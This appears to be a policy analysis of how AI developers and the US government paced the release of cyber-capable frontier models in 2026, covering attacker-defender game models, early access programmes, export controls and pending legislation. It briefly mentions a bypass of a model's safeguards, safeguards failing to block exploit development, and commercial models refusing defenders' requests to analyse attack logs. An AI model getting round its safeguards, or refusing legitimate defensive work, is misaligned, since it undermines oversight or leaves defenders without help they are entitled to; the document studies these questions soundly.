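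The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and release a patch. Users then install it gradually, reaching full coverage in about nine weeks. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. A better AI model raises the chance that each step succeeds in a given week, but it doesn't make users install patches faster.

Nobody has measured those weekly chances. The researchers had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the chances from published test results. For Mythos Preview, the average estimates were 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing one. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, they were 22%, 14%, 24% and 29%. A step with a 25% chance each week takes four weeks on average, so the estimates imply these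 times for a single flaw:

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Average time to release a patch | Average time to a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

When the attacker and defender both switch to the better model, both get faster, but the attacker's lead doubles from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender has the better model, the patch comes out first.

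The full game gives a similar result. When both sides moved together from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent, but the defender's losses barely changed. When the attacker stayed one model behind, losses were 28% lower than when both sides had Mythos Preview. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks, which cut attack frequency by about a fifth compared with releasing to both sides at once.

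The researchers also tested whether errors in the estimates would change the decision. Across four steps between models, giving defenders some early access was best in 80% to 95% of random draws from the range of estimates. The best length of early access is much less certain. It was 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 with one, and it depends on a weekly cost of delay that the researchers chose themselves.

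The game's most important simplification is that the attacker cannot find a substitute during the window. At Commey's baseline rate, sophisticated adversaries would have a 35% chance of finding one within 168 days. The game also gives the new model to all defenders at once, but a real programme would leave most of them out. Because one AI model played all five experts, their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. The 168-day figure is less convincing than the finding that a lead matters more to defenders than a better model for everyone, because that finding follows mainly from the defender having more steps to complete.

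A company may restrict access to a model for a shorter or longer time than is best for society. Landolt and colleagues note that the company itself bears the cost of delay, which can lead it to release too soon. Commey points out that controlled access also protects a company's subscriptions and gives it data about its customers, so it may keep a model restricted for longer than security requires.

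### Who gains more from AI

Both analyses depend on how well each side turns AI into results, which researchers have argued about for years. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then asked how AI might change each. Attackers choose whom to strike and when, and need only one success, while defenders design their own networks, can monitor them and can recover from an attack. Lohn concluded that there is no single answer, because AI would strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others.

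Other early studies expected attackers to gain more than defenders, at least for a time. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) predicted this in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, although most AI attacks on software then existed only in research. Attackers were already using AI on a large scale for fraud and other attacks on people. The researchers recommended giving defenders early access to new models.

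*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, found that AI had so far helped defenders on balance but named three factors that could reverse this. The best models might become too expensive for defenders to use on every system, while attackers could still afford to use them on one. AI might also automate whole attacks. Finally, attackers who do not care about collateral damage can tolerate unreliable AI more easily than a hospital can.

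The warning about automation has largely come true on test networks, where models had completed whole attacks by December 2026. The concern about cost looks weaker so far, because Project Glasswing was short of people to check and fix flaws, not computing power to find them.

Reliability remains a serious problem for defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that without standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, organisations that need high reliability struggle to adopt them. In September, Martin reported that Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, similarly said defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. The National Academies expect this to change eventually. Defenders can see their own systems in far more detail than outsiders, so AI that constantly checks and repairs those systems could give them a lasting advantage.

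Evidence from real attacks is still thin. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that in March 2026 the NCSC said attacks by the models then available tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In November Switzerland confirmed its first five cases of attacks using AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. These five cases don't give a reliable success rate, because victims are more likely to notice and report an attack that works.

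### What early access did for Glasswing's partners

The best evidence on releasing a model to defenders first comes from Project Glasswing. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied 13 large US organisations that received Mythos Preview in April and May. Mosk compared them mainly with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms had already barred from its models.

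Relative to the Chinese companies, the partners more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, and companies fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This is consistent with the backlog among open-source maintainers, because Mosk measured repair times only for disclosed flaws, and Anthropic reported that its partners had found thousands more.

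Companies without access may also have received part of the benefit. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some of the 57% drop may continue an earlier trend.

The results on attacks are weaker. Relative to the Chinese companies, the share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not clearly change. Before the launch, the partners disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited roughly 6.5 of them, or 1.9%, within three months. If disclosures rise by two-thirds and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1.1% even though no attacks are prevented. Attackers were not using most of the additional flaws. Mosk calls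 the fall in the share suggestive, and the data cannot rule out a moderate rise or fall in the number of attacks.

Mosk found no sign that attackers used the additional flaws, even though publishing them could have given attackers many more targets and the amount of public exploit code rose by about two-thirds. Fixing flaws before anyone exploits them might also prevent attacks after the period the study covered. But Mosk could not see whether users installed the patches. The study is therefore good evidence that early access helps large software makers find and fix flaws, but it does little to show that hospitals became safer as a result.

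### When nobody can take the model back

The case for speeding up a release is strongest when dangerous adversaries already have an adequate substitute. Withholding the model then deprives defenders of it without reducing those adversaries' capability. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that defenders need open-weight models to avoid depending on a few companies. Hugging Face's responders had that problem when commercial models refused to analyse their attack logs.

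A developer that discovers a mistake can withdraw hosted access to a model, but it cannot withdraw weights it has published. In an invented example, a release has a 90% chance of bringing a net gain of $100 million in its first year and a 10% chance of causing $1.5 billion in net harm. If nobody can reverse the release, the expected result is a loss of $60 million. If the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it after a month of harm, it is a gain of $77.5 million. A developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is therefore has good reason to offer hosted access well before it publishes the weights.

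A model's built-in safeguards may do little to limit the damage from its release. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. However, a release adds much less risk if an open-weight model with the same capability is already available.

The benefits of open weights can also be smaller than they seem. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download the model but not run it. Commey suggests giving important defenders a vetted model to run on their own machines without necessarily publishing it. This would have met much of Hugging Face's need while keeping the model from opportunistic attackers, though each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

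### Attackers with no other option

The strongest reason not to release a model just because a foreign state has a substitute is that release would also help low-skilled attackers. The state may already have the capability, but a teenager who cannot set up a large open-weight model may not. Such people would gain almost the full capability from the release, and many defenders would have to deal with them at once.

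The number of new attackers can still be a poor guide to harm, since novices often fail or choose small targets. Safeguards that experts know how to remove can also deter many novices. Commey assumes, as a baseline, that safeguards on open weights prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse but make the model 13% less useful to defenders. In the earlier invented example, safeguards would avoid $18.6 million of harm but lose $13 million of protection. The net loss from release would fall from $19 million to about $13 million, so release would still do more harm than good.

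A developer can do better by releasing a model early only to people who can write patches, such as a hospital's software supplier, and giving the public a hosted version with stronger safeguards.

### Defenders who cannot keep up

Early access does little for defenders who cannot repair the flaws they find. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models attackers as stopping their search for a flaw once the defender's rate of discovery multiplied by its rate of repair passes a threshold. The threshold rises with the value of a successful attack and falls with the cost of attacking. If AI doubles the rate of discovery but the extra reports halve the rate of repair, the product is unchanged and attackers are no more likely to give up.

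*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers who attract other attackers to the same unpatched flaw. In this model, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and effective patching. Real attackers cannot grow in number without limit, but the result is still a reason not to improve discovery alone. Landolt and colleagues likewise found that the defender's losses depended most on how quickly patches were written and tested.

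Slow defenders are therefore a reason to delay public release, but only while the delay holds attackers back. In Commey's analysis, if defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and adversaries take three months to find a substitute, a one-year window gives defenders an 11% chance of a head start. Even an endless window would leave that chance at about 11%. In that situation, paying for engineers would help the hospital more than extending the window.

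Commey proposes tying the end of a window to milestones for defenders, such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that could not install the patches on their own. With milestones alone, one slow participant could hold up everyone outside the programme. The developer could also set a final date, which would put pressure on participants as the 90-day deadline does on software makers. If a comparable open-weight model appeared before then, the developer could bring the date forward, at least for defenders still waiting for access.

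## How governments and companies paced releases in 2026

Between April and the end of June 2026, AI companies and the US government decided four times to hold back a powerful model. They gave different reasons, and the public waited for very different lengths of time.

| Decision | Who had access at first | Time until wider access | Stated reason | Condition for wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
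| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, 7 April | About 50 organisations | Nine weeks until Fable 5, a public model with strong safeguards | The model's hacking ability | None announced |
| OpenAI restricts GPT-5.4-Cyber, 14 April | Vetted security firms, organisations and researchers | No end date, but the public could use ordinary GPT-5.4 | The model refuses less security work | Each applicant proves they are a defender |
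| US controls exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Nobody, once Anthropic complied | 14 days for over 100 US institutions, 19 for the public | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | Commerce Department satisfied with the safeguards |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request, 26 June | 20 partners | 13 days | Government testing | Government approval |

### Restricted access and "controlled acceleration"

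*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recounts that Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available when it announced the model. Anthropic's partners included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, having doubled the number of staff working on safeguards. Better safeguards made the wider release possible, even though most of the reported open-source flaws were still unpatched.

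OpenAI chose to admit many more defenders, opening its access programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Only the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can examine a program for flaws or malicious code without seeing its source code. OpenAI thought its existing safeguards were good enough for a broad release of its current models, and expected versions of those safeguards to be good enough for more powerful models.

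OpenAI set out its reasoning later that month in an action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It argued that criminals will use whatever tools they can get and that a few American companies are unlikely to keep their lead for long, so confining the best models to a few partners would waste the time that lead provides. It proposed "controlled acceleration", which means getting advanced models to trusted defenders quickly while keeping the ability to monitor and stop misuse. OpenAI recognised that many small hospitals and water utilities could not run such models themselves, and planned to reach them through security companies and government programmes.

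Under this approach, OpenAI can also slow a release after it has begun. If the risk rises, it can block more requests, lower each account's usage limit, move users to a lower tier or remove their access.

The early evidence does not show which approach protected more people. OpenAI reported in April that Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 of critical or high severity. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. These counts are hard to compare because OpenAI did not report how many flaws its tool had found in total, and the tool had been in use for months before the April expansion.

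### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models exceed the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".

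The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose "trusted partners" for early access. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days for government review, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, not before public release. If the partners then had a four-month defender-first window, the public would wait about five months in all. The order doesn't specify how long the partners' early access lasts or what conditions would end it.

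The order connects early access to help for defenders. It requires CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and it also created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. But it provides no new money and only directs officials to check whether existing grants could support people developing AI that detects vulnerabilities, although finding flaws was already the fastest part of the process.

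The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the same section nevertheless creates a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory system would need.

### The June export controls

Ten days later, before the framework existed, the government stopped a release. On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.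 A provider that already held verified identity records might have been able to keep serving some of its American customers.

The government's concerns are only partly clear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon's researchers had found. Officials had also objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to partners they considered too closely linked to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Each concern calls for a different remedy, since a better classifier might block the bypass but would not stop an approved partner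 from sharing its access.

Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It later reported that these models included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, so blocking foreigners from Fable 5 could not have kept that capability from China. The objection is weaker for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was, by Anthropic's own description, better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

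The process was also unpredictable. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research institute, noted that there was no report of an expert-led evaluation before the government imposed the controls. Legal experts cited by Reuters questioned whether the Commerce Department had the power to impose them, since people use these models over the internet and export rules do not control remote access. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) describes the order as a significant new use of the law.

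On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for other partners, including foreign ones.

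By then CAISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's method. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Anthropic's staff would help with the tests, and officials could examine both the models and their safeguards. The government never published a test the models had to pass.

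The classifier is the episode's clearest gain in protection, but no public evidence shows that the controls stopped an attack. The losses they caused are just as poorly measured. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, but gives no figures. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

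The interruption probably reduced repair work only modestly, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and defenders already had far more reported flaws than they could fix in two weeks. It would have mattered more to an organisation using Mythos 5 to respond to an attack. It also showed foreign defenders that the US government could cut off their tools in an evening. Semafor reported that this dependence frustrated European officials.

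### Two weeks of testing for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once. Two White House offices asked it to start with a smaller group while the government tested the model's security, and OpenAI told its staff that 20 partners would get access first, according to Quartz (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a memo that the government was approving customers individually. OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government which partners were taking part.

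OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) promised wider access "in the coming weeks" but named no result that the model had to achieve first. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working exploit without help, so the company rated it below "Critical". It still considered a phased release reasonable because tests cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. But it did not want government approval of this kind to become the long-term default, since that would keep the best tools from defenders and other users.

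Quartz (2026) reported that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July and that the public rollout began the next day. The thirteen-day preview makes more sense as a safety test than as a head start for defenders. It may have been long enough to find mistakes in safeguards, one of OpenAI's aims, but not to protect many hospitals. Under Commey's formula for a defender-first window, defenders who need six months on average would have about a 7% chance of getting protection in place before the window closed or sophisticated attackers found a substitute.

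### From August to December

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework for testing AI models. It did not disclose the document, the measures used in testing or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

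This secrecy makes the framework hard to assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside check. It also notes that no public criteria exist for becoming a trusted partner. It recommends that independent, government-funded research centres assess the tests and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish the criteria. Outside assessment would take time, but some of these centres already have the secure buildings and staff needed.

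On 30 September, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The European Commission has firmer legal powers. Since August, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act and, if necessary, restrict their availability in the EU.

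Companies also continued to pace their own releases. OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra back until September, and Anthropic gradually widened access to its Mythos models. From November, the open weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro gave attackers and defenders worldwide a comparable model, regardless of what the US government or Anthropic decided about access to Mythos.

### Does restriction buy useful time?

Supporters of restriction think society needs time to adapt after a dangerous capability first appears and before it spreads. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), a former and a current staff member of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compare restriction to a quarantine, which slows an infection but does not cure it. They think it can give defenders time to deal with a large number of newly found flaws. But restriction also delays a model's other benefits, makes the developer's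 claims harder to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

They want governments to use the time to do three things. The first is to prioritise help for services such as water and energy and for software that many organisations share. The second is to turn models into tools for particular kinds of defender. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, and one team is building a simulated hospital to test them. The third is to get the tools to organisations that cannot install them alone, for example by paying for engineers to work inside a utility.

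Ee and Kraprayoon wrote in June that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for this. Both have since added training or on-site help, but most of OpenAI's $1 billion pledge is still credits for its own models. The available time may also be shorter than Ee and Kraprayoon assumed, because they expected open-weight models to lag by about eight months and AISI estimates four to seven.

Critics of restriction doubt that it delays attackers much, because they can use other models. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* calls restriction "necessary but not sufficient". In one of its experiments, a system built around a very small open-weight model found all nine flaws the researchers had planted in a program. Without the system's hand-built parts, the same model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program. The danger therefore depends partly on the software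 around a model, though building that software takes skill that many criminals lack.

Project Glasswing fits the paper's argument that restriction gives makers time to fix particular products more than it limits the wider capability. Mozilla could use its early access to repair Firefox, and everyone who installed the update benefited. Those repairs did not protect a water utility whose control software nobody had checked. Restriction is therefore easiest to justify when the makers of widely used products have early access and enough staff to act on it.

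A separate objection is about who decides. The Cato Institute calls the voluntary system licensing in disguise. The Center for American Progress, on the left, reaches much the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It accepts that the June controls may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use secret approvals to favour a political ally or a company in which he has invested. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical evidence.

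### Three proposals in Congress

Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What it would add | Likely effect on timing |
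|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Every covered release waits for a decision |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for some harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Testing could start earlier, but the government could also slow development itself |
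| Revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Releases could go ahead unless the government stepped in |

The MONITOR Act would change the timing of releases most directly, because companies could no longer treat silence from the regulator as permission to go ahead. The delay would depend on how quickly the regulator could test models and whether it had a deadline. Placing evaluators inside companies could shorten the delay, since they could find problems before a model was finished. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so they would not apply until July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

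None of the proposals is likely to affect the next few releases. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed. No US law could stop Moonshot from publishing its weights in China.

### Conditions that could set the pace

A release plan could specify in advance which conditions would slow or speed up the release. Governments and companies already use some such conditions, but they seldom publish numbers for them.

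| Condition | Possible measure | Effect on wider access | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Success rate on hard cyber tests | A high rate slows it | The NSA's classified threshold and OpenAI's "Critical" level |
| Safeguards | How often expert testers get round them | Frequent success slows it | CAISI's tests before Fable 5 returned |
| Substitutes | Whether an open-weight model does as well on the same tests | A match speeds it up | Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, but no known release plan |
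| Patch coverage | Share of serious flaws that makers have fixed and users have patched | A high share speeds it up | No known release plan |
| Misuse | Confirmed attacks through the provider's accounts | A rise slows it | OpenAI's controls after launch, with no published trigger |

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra although it had reached the "Critical" capability threshold, so reaching that level affects the company's precautions but does not rule out public release. A threshold based on testing the model alone could also miss what it can do with better software around it. Testers would need to try the model with the best publicly available tools and repeat the test when those tools improve.

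Patch coverage would not work well as the only condition, as the 2026 figures show. If Anthropic had held back wider access to Mythos-class models until maintainers fixed half of the open-source flaws it had reported, they would have fixed only 12% by 2 November. At their recent pace, reaching half would have taken another 83 weeks, even if Anthropic had reported no more flaws. Attackers could have used Kimi K3.1 Pro for most of that time. If Anthropic had also planned to lift the restriction once an open-weight model matched Mythos 5, the restriction would have ended in November.

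Like Sistany's release coverage, patch coverage can rise because a company reports fewer flaws or chooses easy ones. To prevent this, an outside body could select several hundred confirmed, serious flaws at the start of the window and follow only those. It would also need to scan a sample of hospitals and utilities to see whether they had installed the patches.

Governments have some reason to keep their test tasks secret, since developers could train models to do well or badly on them. But governments could still publish the threshold, each model's result and the deadline for a decision. A hospital's software supplier would then know roughly how long it had to prepare.
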